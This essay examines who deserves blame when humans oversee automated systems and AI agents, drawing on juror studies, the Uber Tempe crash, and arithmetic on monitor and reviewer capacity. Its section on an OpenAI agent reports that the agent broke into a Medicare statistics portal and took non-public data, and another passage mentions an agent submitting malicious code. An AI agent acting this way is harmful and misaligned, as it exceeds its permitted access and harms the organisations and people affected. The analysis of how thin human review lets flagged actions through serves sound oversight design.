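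Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as something that "gets everything perfect", and are more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes errors. This explanation is plausible when the AI found the bleed, but it doesn't fit the drop from 50% to 33% well, because in those versions the radiologist and the AI agreed. Perhaps participants who learned the error rate thought it was reasonable to rely on an all-clear that is usually right, or concluded that the bleed must have been hard to see.

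The second experiment kept the AI's finding the same and changed the radiologist's routine. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed after an AI system had flagged the scan as abnormal. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the flag. In the other, the radiologist looked at it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist who looked once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who looked twice. The study appeared in Nature Health in March 2026.

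This is not necessarily irrational, since the participants had to decide whether the radiologist had taken enough care, and looking twice is more careful than looking once. But a routine that makes someone look careful does not necessarily make them more accurate. In Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, people who formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer did no better than the others. A deployer could therefore adopt a second look that protects its reviewers in court but catches no more failures.

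A reviewer who approves a flagged action is in a similar position to the radiologist who overrules the AI. If the action turns out to be harmful, the log records both the automated warning and her decision to go ahead. The first experiment's results suggest that she would be blamed more than if the monitor had not flagged the action, even if she had otherwise seen the same information. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, argues that this makes it too risky for radiologists to disagree with AI: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

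The error rate that would help the reviewer most is the share of flags that are false alarms, which is about five in six on the furniture shop's figures from earlier. Approving an action that the system marked as high risk sounds much less damning to someone who knows that the reviewer would have been wrong to stop most actions marked that way. An outsider would learn this only if somebody had kept the figures and chose to bring them up.

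The comparison's biggest limit is that the radiologist could have seen the bleed in the image, while nothing on the evening-shift reviewer's screen showed that the refunds program used the column. The juror studies therefore show that a machine's warning adds to the blame for a failure that a person could have caught. They don't show that people would blame someone just as much for a failure that nobody in that position could have caught, as the second premise requires.

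The participants also read a short description alone, without hearing from lawyers or deliberating with other jurors. They judged the radiologist rather than dividing the blame between the radiologist, the hospital and the AI's developer, so neither study can show whether blaming the radiologist reduced the blame on anyone else. And an employed reviewer is much more likely to be judged by her manager than by a jury.

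### The crash in Tempe

The court proceedings over the Uber crash that opens Elish's article have ended, and they show what can happen to the person whose job is to watch an automated system. The fullest official account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates the causes of accidents and does not assign fault or blame.

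On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 miles per hour. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, where her job was to take over in an emergency. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not track her path across the road. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its test drivers met such people routinely and Uber trained them for it.

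The software determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such situations, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The driver got no warning when that second began. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, as the car started a plan to slow down gently.

Other decisions by Uber had removed protections that might have made up for this. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its standard braking avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.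 (The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.)

In the autumn of 2017, Uber went from two people in each test car to one, which let it put more cars on the road. The remaining person had to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet. Uber had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely looked at the recordings. The division that ran the tests had no safety department or dedicated safety manager.

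Vasquez was not watching the road. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, against company policy. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The last glance began about six seconds before the impact and ended about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet, but the tablet's records showed that she had not been using it.

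By the time she looked up it was too late to stop. A car travelling at speed $v$ that brakes at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 43 miles per hour, with the hardest braking the police thought possible on that road, this comes to about 67 feet. One second before the impact the car was about 60 feet from Herzberg, so it would have hit her even if Vasquez had braked fully at that instant, though more slowly.

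The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had longer, between two and four seconds, to notice Herzberg and start to respond. It concluded that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Four days after the crash, police drove the same car towards the site at night and could see an officer with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The test was easier than real driving, because the car was going at 5 miles per hour and the officer at the wheel was watching for a pedestrian. But investigators who visited the site found it considerably brighter than it looks in the car's video.

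So Tempe is a poor example of a failure that the operator could not have caught, but it is not a simple case of carelessness either. On monitoring automation for failures, the NTSB wrote that "humans are very poor at this task", and it described long distraction as a typical effect of overseeing a system that rarely goes wrong. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber relied on her attention as its last line of defence but did little to maintain it or check for it. Still, streaming a show is a deliberate act, unlike a lapse in attention, and she knew that the rules forbade using a phone.

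### Who paid for the Tempe crash

When a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, the first headlines were about the car. According to Elish, coverage turned to the driver fairly quickly, after newly released video showed her glancing down. Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver.

The NTSB's final report spread responsibility much more widely. It gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of drivers and its lack of measures against complacency, all of which the report traced to an inadequate safety culture. They also included Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transportation department. A reader who wants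 a single culprit will probably stop at the probable cause and blame the driver. But 11 of the report's 19 findings concern Uber's system, the company's decisions or the changes it made after the crash, so the investigators were hardly protecting Uber's reputation.

Prosecutors treated the two parties very differently. Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of neighbouring Yavapai County. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and sent the case back to Maricopa County for further review. The letter does not explain the finding, but it recommends an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". Polk wrote it in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report on what Uber had done wrong.

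In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to The Independent. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in an Arizona law journal, explains that the offence could be reduced from a felony to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona.

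Uber did not escape all consequences, but the only criminal conviction was the driver's. The case fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone better than anything in the vignette experiments does, because the person nearest to the machine faced the most serious legal charge while the company that designed the arrangement faced none. It supports the second premise only in part, because Vasquez was blamed for a failure she could have caught. Prosecutors would have had a much weaker case against a driver who had watched the road throughout and still reacted too late, though the press might still have blamed that driver.

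### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

The best-documented AI agent incident disclosed in 2026 is evidence against the idea that blame usually falls on the people who oversee an agent. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

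The agent obtained non-public data, but OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company did not notify the government until 10 September.

The public complaints were about OpenAI. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long" to reveal what had happened (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He raised the incident in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*).

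The government's plans also concern companies. They include a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) describes a rapid review which recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents and options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Such offences usually punish an organisation for not stopping wrongdoing done on its behalf, so this one would probably target firms rather than the employee who missed the warning signs.

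Some Australian staff could easily have been made scapegoats. OpenAI sent its notification to an inbox where members of the public report security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first looked at it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email arrived. The government did receive some of the criticism, since the incident exposed gaps in the country's own cyber defences, according to Pearlman (2026) in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. But those gaps are an institutional failing, and someone more senior than the staff who checked the inbox presumably approved the daily check.

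The Medicare breach is a counterexample to the idea that people always blame the nearest human, though it is weaker than it first appears. OpenAI found the breach by searching old records, which suggests that nobody had been approving the agent's actions one at a time. Unlike the furniture shop's log, the agent's log had no reviewer's name in it, so the company was the obvious party to blame.

The breach also lacked Elish's two conditions for a crumple zone, which are immediate publicity and automation that behaves as designed. The affected agency was not told for nearly three months, and by then OpenAI had investigated and accepted that its agent was responsible. No one had intended a request for research on medical spending to end in a break-in. The breach resembles the Therac-25 overdoses in both respects.

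A better test of the second premise than the Medicare breach would be an incident in which a named employee had approved the harmful action a few days before it became news. In the incident AISI reported, a software maintainer refused an agent's malicious code. If the maintainer had accepted it, people might have asked why AISI's agent had submitted the code, or why the maintainer had let it in, and their reaction would have helped test the premise.

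### Discipline inside a firm

Reviewers risk blame from their employers as well as from the public. The customers who didn't get their refunds will blame the furniture shop because they don't know the evening-shift reviewer exists, but her manager can look up who approved the deletion. The press could hold the company entirely responsible while the company gives her a formal warning.

Outsiders rarely see such decisions, but the NTSB learned of some while investigating the fatal crash in Tempe. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's managers identified 18 drivers of its test cars who had broken the rule against using a phone. The company retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Vasquez had never been disciplined and had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. Uber suspended her after the crash and laid her off in May 2018, when it closed its Tempe operations.

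The 18 drivers had broken a rule rather than missed a failure they could not have caught, so their treatment does not directly support the second premise. But it does show how a company can treat a problem with the job as a series of problems with individuals. Managers checked the recordings infrequently, usually after someone reported a possible violation, so they probably missed other violations. Eighteen cases in eleven months were a sign that drivers were not paying attention to the road, and during those months Uber removed the second person from its cars.

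After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed cameras that sound a chime and alert a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. Uber told investigators that it used the camera system for coaching. All of these measures would have been available a year earlier, when the company was dismissing people.

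Public anger at a company could make things worse for its reviewers if managers want to show they have dealt with the person responsible. It could also protect them, because a company that has publicly accepted the blame looks hypocritical if it then punishes a junior employee. The Medicare case doesn't show which effect is more common. The Australian government accepted all 18 of the rapid review's recommendations but did not publish the findings, so the public cannot tell whether the review criticised anyone by name.

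## When a reviewer deserves blame

The third premise of the argument is that a person deserves blame only for what they could have known about and acted on. Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). On one standard account, described in the same encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility*, having control means being able to do otherwise, so nobody is to blame for failing to do what they could not do.

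The knowledge condition is harder to apply. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems blameless. But if there was a warning sign above it that he didn't bother to read, his ignorance is arguably his own fault, and most philosophers think such ignorance doesn't fully excuse people. The evening-shift reviewer also pressed a button without knowing what it would do, so whether she deserves blame depends largely on why she didn't know.

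### Blameworthy, answerable and liable

Deserving blame is different from being liable, which means having to bear a legal or financial consequence, and from being answerable, which means owing others an explanation.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a researcher whose agent manages her appointments. Each refusal is reasonable on its own, but over a week the agent turns away many students who need supervision. The students can fairly ask her to explain. She might justify the refusals by showing that they were right. Or she might admit that they were wrong but offer an excuse, for example that she could not reasonably have foreseen the pattern. She is open to blame only if she can do neither.

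Baum and colleagues argue that the researcher owes this explanation even if she did nothing wrong, because she had a chance to take precautions. Kiener (2025) calls this "strict moral answerability" and uses it to solve a puzzle from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We don't blame the driver, but we would find it odd if he walked away as a bystander might.

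The furniture shop's finance director can likewise ask the reviewer why she approved the deletion. She can reply that the command matched the summary and that nothing on her screen mentioned the refunds program. That is a good excuse, and her manager is better placed to explain why the screen left this out. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI tends to produce an abundance of responsible people rather than a responsibility gap, and Baum and colleagues add that one person's answerability does not reduce anyone else's. So the finance director can fairly ask the reviewer for an explanation, but it would be unfair to hear her excuse, blame her anyway and never ask the manager.

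### What an overloaded reviewer lacks

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs causal power (she can make a real difference to the system or its effects), epistemic access (she knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it), self-control (which includes being able to keep her attention on the task) and fitting intentions (she wants to do the job properly).

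Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for reducing the risk if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. They warn against reading this as a legal definition. An employer who accepts it cannot say that a reviewer knew too little to oversee an agent and also hold her responsible for failing to. But a reviewer who could do the job and doesn't care to is responsible, even though her oversight is ineffective.

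Suppose the shop sends a reviewer forty requests an hour. Her stop button works, so she has causal power. She probably lacks epistemic access to most requests, because she can't read them. By the end of the shift she may also lack self-control. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which could be so dull that a normal person's mind would inevitably wander. They treat all these conditions as matters of degree and don't say how much is enough, so we can conclude from their account that overload reduces her responsibility, but not by how much.

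Taken literally, their account also has the awkward consequence that a reviewer who turned up drunk would not be responsible for anything she missed, because they mention intoxication as a way to lose self-control. To blame her, we have to look at what she did before the shift.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) allows for this. It sets out the standard of human control that the hospital experiment used, which counts the people who operate a system as part of that system. The first condition, "tracking", is that the system would have acted differently if the relevant human reasons had been different. The paper describes image-recognition software that seemed able to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in the background of most wolf photographs, so it was usually right without recognising wolves. A reviewer who approves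 forty requests an hour unread is also usually right, because most requests are harmless. But she would have approved the harmful ones too, so the arrangement fails the tracking condition however conscientious she is.

The second condition, "tracing", requires that the same person understands the system and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of a failure, a weapon's programmers know its limits but leave responsibility to the military commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. At the furniture shop, the developers of the approval screen may know that summaries don't list other programs that use the data, but assume the reviewer checks for them. The reviewer knows her name goes on the approval, but assumes the summary is complete. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would see a responsibility gap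 here. I think the gap is partly avoidable, since whoever set up the process could have discovered the misunderstanding by talking to both sides.

Tracing can also lead back to the reviewer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots whose aircraft have automatic collision avoidance. Before taking off, a pilot should check that he will be able to do his job in the aircraft. If he could have checked but didn't, and later can't prevent a collision, he may be responsible because of that earlier failure. But he has to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of this checking, and if they fail to do their part, they may be responsible instead. Designers should make such checks reasonably easy. A new reviewer should therefore ask what the summaries leave out, and the shop should make sure someone can tell her.

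### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the log does contain an entry showing that the refunds program reads the column. The reviewer is trained and rested, and has the full ten minutes. Most of her colleagues would find the entry in that time, but she reads carelessly, misses it and approves the deletion. She deserves some blame.

If the evidence is missing from the log, as in the original story, the reviewer doesn't deserve blame, because nothing she did earlier caused her ignorance.

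If the entry is in the log but the request lapses after 90 seconds, the reviewer can't be expected to find it. But she knows she hasn't read the log. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues that people who are unsure whether an action is permissible can deserve blame for going ahead, even if their uncertainty is not their fault. So the time limit excuses her for missing the entry, but not necessarily for approving a deletion she hadn't checked.

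Whether a reviewer deserves blame depends on whether she could realistically have refused. Sterz and colleagues distinguish "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference, from real options that are merely unattractive. If an engineer picks up lapsed requests in the morning, the reviewer should have let this one lapse, and she deserves blame for approving it. If the software keeps sending lapsed requests back to her until she approves them, she deserves little or none. The case is harder if she could refuse but each refusal counts against her in her performance review. That makes refusing unattractive, and I think it reduces her blame without removing it, especially when the command would delete customers' data.

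**She was tired.** In this case the reviewer has her ten minutes back, but she is in the eleventh hour of her shift and overlooks the entry. People predictably make this kind of mistake, and philosophers disagree about whether they are to blame for it. In one standard example, a mother leaves the family dog in a hot car for what should be a few minutes, gets caught up in a long dispute at her children's school and forgets the dog. She meant no harm and did nothing obviously wrong beforehand, but many people think she is to blame because she should and could have remembered. Murray and Vargas argue in *Vigilance and Control* that many such lapses are failures of appropriate vigilance, and that people can be culpable for them.

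"Could have remembered" is hard to define. One proposal is that it means she would have remembered in a suitable range of similar situations. The shop could measure this for its reviewers. Suppose nine in ten rested reviewers find the entry, but only three in ten find it in the eleventh hour of a shift. The second figure seems more relevant because she was in her eleventh hour. On that basis she deserves little blame, and whoever scheduled the shift deserves more. If she had instead been tired because she stayed out all night before a normal shift, she would deserve more blame.

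Suppose instead that the reviewer had twice told her manager in writing that she couldn't read logs properly after eight hours, and the manager did nothing. She would then have done what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask of the pilot, so it would be hard to trace the failure to an earlier fault of hers. The manager knew about the problem and could have fixed it, which meets both conditions for blame. But the reviewer would still be to blame if she had noticed the entry and approved the deletion anyway.

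**She had hidden her lack of expertise.** In this version, the entry is in database code that she can't read, although she told the shop at her interview that she could. That evening she is as unable to catch the problem as if the entry weren't there, but she created this situation. The philosopher Holly Smith calls an act that leaves a person ignorant in this way a "benighting act", and someone who is to blame for the act can also be to blame for its results.

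How much blame carries over from her lie depends on what she had to foresee. Some philosophers require her to have foreseen this particular kind of harm, while others think it is enough to foresee that someone might be harmed. The second view seems more sensible here, because anyone who lies about being able to read commands can expect to approve a bad one eventually. But she would deserve no blame for her lack of expertise if she had been honest about it and the shop had given her the job anyway. Her case would also be different if she had sincerely thought she could read the code, like the developer who reviewed every line of code in an unfamiliar programming language.

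**She had stopped reading.** This reviewer is rested and trained and has enough time, but after months of harmless requests she approves new ones without opening them. She could have caught the failure, so she was careless in the ordinary sense. Of these reviewers, she and the one who lied at her interview have the weakest excuses.

Sterz and colleagues discuss "learned carelessness", which can develop when a system works reliably for a long time, and they leave open whether it is a loss of self-control or a change in intentions. Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen, hold that people deserve blame for acting in ignorance only if their ignorance traces back to a moment when they knowingly did wrong. A reviewer who gradually became careless without deciding to may have had no such moment.

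Most philosophers reject this view because it would excuse too many people. One reply is that a belief can count even when the person isn't thinking about it. If someone had asked the reviewer whether she was supposed to open the requests, she would have said yes. That seems enough for her to deserve blame, although an employer that noticed the habit and did nothing about it deserves some too.

Finally, suppose she had stopped reading and the entry wasn't in the log either. She deserves blame for approving a command unread, but not for the failed refunds, because reading it would not have prevented them. The same is true of a reviewer who carelessly approves a request without knowing that her stop button is disconnected. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made cases like this famous, in which a person acts badly of their own accord but something they don't know about would have produced the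 same result anyway. Many people think such a person is still to blame for what they did. We can agree and still deny that the reviewer is to blame for harm she couldn't have prevented.

### Accepting the job

Someone might object that when the reviewer took the job and the pay, she agreed to be responsible for what she approved. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) defends a version of this idea for military robots. It proposes "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever a robot does, partly in exchange for the prestige of the office.

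An agreement like this can make someone answerable, and perhaps liable, but it is much less clear that it can make them blameworthy. If I promise to pay for any damage my neighbour's dog does, the promise doesn't make me careless when the dog bites someone. The reviewer is also in a weaker position than a military commander. She gets an hourly wage rather than prestige, and when she signs her contract she may not know how often monitors and summaries are wrong. Her manager accepted a job too, probably a better-paid one, so if accepting the job makes the reviewer blameworthy, the same argument applies at least as strongly to the manager.

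The objection does show that accepting a job creates duties. The reviewer has to read what she can, ask about what she can't read, and admit when she doesn't know enough to judge an action. She deserves blame if she neglects these duties without a good excuse.

### Earlier choices and ordinary negligence

Another objection is that the third premise covers only the moment of approval. A reviewer who works through an impossible queue for six months has many chances to tell someone. If she says nothing, that is a choice, and blame for it can extend to the failures that follow. Murray argues in *The Place of the Trace* that theories that base responsibility on control can explain some kinds of negligence only by tracing responsibility to an earlier point.

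I think this objection succeeds, and the revised premise should be that a person deserves blame only for what they could have known about and acted on, either at the time or earlier. This weakens the argument that reviewers are scapegoated, because some reviewers who could not have caught a failure when it happened could have prevented it earlier.

But the amended premise doesn't make every silent reviewer blameworthy. She is blameworthy only if she was able to foresee that the overload could lead to harm, which is difficult if nobody tells her what she has missed. It must also have been reasonable to expect her to speak up. If the manager had already dismissed the same complaint from three colleagues, or had fired one of them for making it, her silence is easy to excuse. The manager had also decided earlier how many requests each reviewer would get, and could see from the log that she was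 approving forty an hour.

A lawyer might think this analysis is unnecessary, because ordinary negligence standards already cover most of these cases. We can ask whether a reasonable reviewer in the same position would have taken more care. This test gives the right answer both when the evidence was hidden and when the reviewer had stopped reading. It also allows for degrees of fault. *Minding Negligence*, an article on criminal law, seeks to explain why negligence is less culpable than other kinds of wrongdoing. A reviewer who misses an entry surely deserves less blame than one who sees it and approves the deletion anyway.

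The test works less well when the job itself is the problem. A reasonable person with forty requests an hour would also miss things, so under the test the reviewer is not at fault. To work out who is, we also have to ask whether a reasonable manager would have given one person that queue. "Reasonable" can't just mean "usual" either, or a whole department of reviewers who never open anything would be blameless. With these two qualifications, the lawyer is mostly right, and the standard supports the third premise rather than refuting it.

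### Feeling responsible

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how the choices available to reviewers affect whether they feel a failure was their fault. 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

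People with only one selectable action felt less responsible than people in each of the other groups. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six options. The groups also did not differ significantly in how responsible they thought the system's developer was, so people with one option did not seem to shift responsibility to the developer.

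Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They warn that this could tempt designers to offer pseudo-choices, which make people feel responsible without giving them a real chance to prevent harm. In their view, a person with only pseudo-choices is not morally responsible, and offering only pseudo-choices should not satisfy laws that require human oversight. They suspect that the option to reject every action in their experiment was a pseudo-choice, because it could not resolve the situation. Participants chose it in fewer than 2% of decisions.

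Faas and colleagues also take their results to show that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice, but nobody had one in the last situation. Participants with six options felt more responsible for that crash than participants with one, though neither group could have prevented it. This suggests that people's sense of responsibility depends on how much choice they appear to have, even when the choice makes no difference. The evidence isn't conclusive, because participants with more options also made more mistakes in the first nine situations and may have been thinking of those when they answered. The participants also weren't professional overseers, and the drone crash wasn't real.

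Feeling responsible is therefore weak evidence that someone deserves blame. A conscientious reviewer may feel guilty about a failure she couldn't have caught, while one who never opens her requests may feel fine. Suppose the furniture shop's engineers routinely reran any command the reviewer stopped, so that her stop button was a pseudo-choice. If she approved the column deletion, her name would still be in the log, and she might well agree with everyone else that the failed refunds were her fault.

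## How much review is possible, and how to test whether it is real

A deployer can work out how many reviewers it needs before it hires any. Imagine a company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day, ten times as many as the furniture shop's. Ten of those actions are harmful. The company's monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions, which makes 9, and 1% of the other 99,990, which makes about 1,000. About 1,009 requests therefore reach people each day, and 9 of them matter. (The company and all its numbers are fictional.)

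If a proper review takes ten minutes, a day's requests take about 168 hours. A reviewer with six useful hours in a shift can get through 36 requests, so the company needs 28 reviewers. If it hires only four, they have just under a minute and a half for each request. One conscientious reviewer can't fix this alone, because if one of the four spends ten minutes on each request, the other three have about 67 seconds for each of theirs.

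### What the monitor and the reviewers catch together

To stop a harmful action, the monitor has to flag it and a reviewer has to refuse it. If the monitor flags a share $c$ of harmful actions, and reviewers refuse a share $r$ of the harmful actions that reach them, then together they stop

$$c\times r.$$

With $c=0.9$ and $r=0.8$, that is 72%. $r$ has to be measured on flagged actions, which may be easier or harder to judge than harmful actions in general.

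A more sensitive monitor raises $c$, but it also lengthens the queue, which probably lowers $r$. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of harmful requests when they have ten minutes or more, 30% when they have a minute and a half, and 10% when they have 17 seconds. These are the results for three settings of the monitor:

| Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Requests a day | Reviewers needed | Time per request with four reviewers | Harmful actions stopped with four reviewers |
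|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% | 107 | 3 | 13 minutes | 56% |
| 90% | 1% | 1,009 | 28 | 86 seconds | 27% |
| 99% | 5% | 5,009 | 139 | 17 seconds | 10% |

The least sensitive setting stops the most harm with four reviewers, but the middle setting is better with 28, when it stops 72%. The right setting therefore depends on how many reviewers there are. It also depends on how quickly their accuracy falls as time runs short, which is a guess here. If reviewers could catch 70% of harmful requests in 86 seconds, the middle setting would be best even with four reviewers.

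Twenty-eight reviewers is also a bare minimum, since it leaves no slack. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one reviewer and requests that arrive at random, the average wait before a review starts is

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

times the average length of a review, where $\rho$ is the share of her time that is in use. With ten-minute reviews, a request waits 40 minutes if she is busy 80% of the time and more than three hours if she is busy 95% of the time. A large team with a shared queue would have shorter waits, but they would still rise steeply near full capacity. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models people checking AI drafts, likewise counts the delay to other tasks as a cost of every extra minute of checking.

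Staffing for the average day isn't enough either. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) tested rules for sending doubtful transactions to human reviewers. On one dataset, the rules sent reviewers an average of 24.1% of cases, but more than 30% in 8.8% of the test periods. On another, they sent an average of 46.0%, but more than 50% in 40.8% of periods. A team with capacity for slightly more than the average would have repeatedly fallen behind.

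The gap can be much wider in practice. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's figures for monitoring its internal agents. The monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of them. Reading them all, at ten minutes each, would take more than 550 reviewers. Anthropic uses software to filter and summarise the flags first, so the 50 are presumably among the more worrying ones. But if an incident produced 5,000 flags that people had to read, it would take them nearly two years at the usual pace. They could presumably read faster in an emergency, but perhaps not fast enough to finish in a week.

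### Fitting the work to the people

The fictional company can hire more reviewers, send fewer requests to the ones it has, or make each request easier to judge. Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty such measures. They mark two as new and take the rest from earlier research, much of it on other kinds of automation. Dhanorkar and colleagues complain that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. So even among the measures with experimental support, most have not been tested with people employed to review agents.

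Making each decision larger can reduce the number of requests. Suppose twelve commands belong to one database change, and a reviewer needs eight minutes to understand the change and two more to check each command. Twelve separate reviews by people new to the change would take two hours, whereas one review of the whole batch would take 32 minutes. Some products already ask users to approve a plan instead of each step, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs. The survey also found that the most informative displays, such as plans and previews of changes, appear with the rarest kinds of approval, while most requests show only a raw command. Users reject far more plans than single requests, which is encouraging but doesn't show that reviewers catch more harm when decisions are larger. A reviewer who approves a plan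 also depends on the agent to follow it.

A deployer can also ban some actions outright. If 300 of the company's daily requests are to delete production data, and its agents never need to do that, a ban saves 50 hours of review a day. In Yan's experiment, participants who could write their own bans mostly chose to have the agent ask them instead, which is some reason for caution. But those participants were supervising their own errands. An employer that knows which actions its business never needs could probably write better rules, although this is untested.

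Automated pre-checks have a much larger record in the field. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that approves code changes when it scores them as low-risk. Across more than 535,000 changes that went through it, the reversal rate was a third of the rate for other changes, and the incident rate was one fiftieth. The system handles changes that were safer to begin with, so the comparison is not causal. Still, a pre-check is meant to pick out safe changes, and with so few incidents among them, human reviewers would have had little to catch. The requests left for human reviewers will be harder on average, so ten minutes each may no longer be enough.

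How much review an agent needs depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Perhaps one system gave better signals of which answers were doubtful. At 10,000 tasks a day, that difference would mean 960 more reviews a day.

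Better evidence could make reviews quicker and more accurate, especially if it doesn't come from the agent. The file system that Zhong and colleagues built shows what an agent changed, regardless of what the agent reported. The display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested mainly reorganised information about the agent's work. It made people faster but hardly more accurate. This suggests that new facts help more than a tidier layout, but neither study compared the two.

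A deployer that wants to test a new display could copy the design of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). In that study, 80 volunteers each used one of four displays to approve or deny 12 requests from an agent. Two of the displays contained the same facts, but one listed them chronologically and the other organised them around the consequences of the action, so a difference between those two groups would come from the layout. The volunteers judged legitimate requests as well as unsafe ones. Without the legitimate requests, a display that made people refuse more of everything would look like an improvement.

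Dissanayake and colleagues found a gap between beginners and advanced programmers, which supports sending requests to reviewers with the relevant expertise. Finding enough experts is difficult. If 300 of the company's 1,009 requests need a database engineer and only one of the four reviewers is qualified, she has 72 seconds for each.

Tate and Yang estimate in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* that experts who check AI-written reports now do more than 80% of the work on a document, up from about 20%. Overloaded experts sometimes let errors through, and if they resign, their employers may replace them with junior staff who trust AI more. The article is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does, because the percentages are rough estimates and the article draws on a panel discussion with people from industry.

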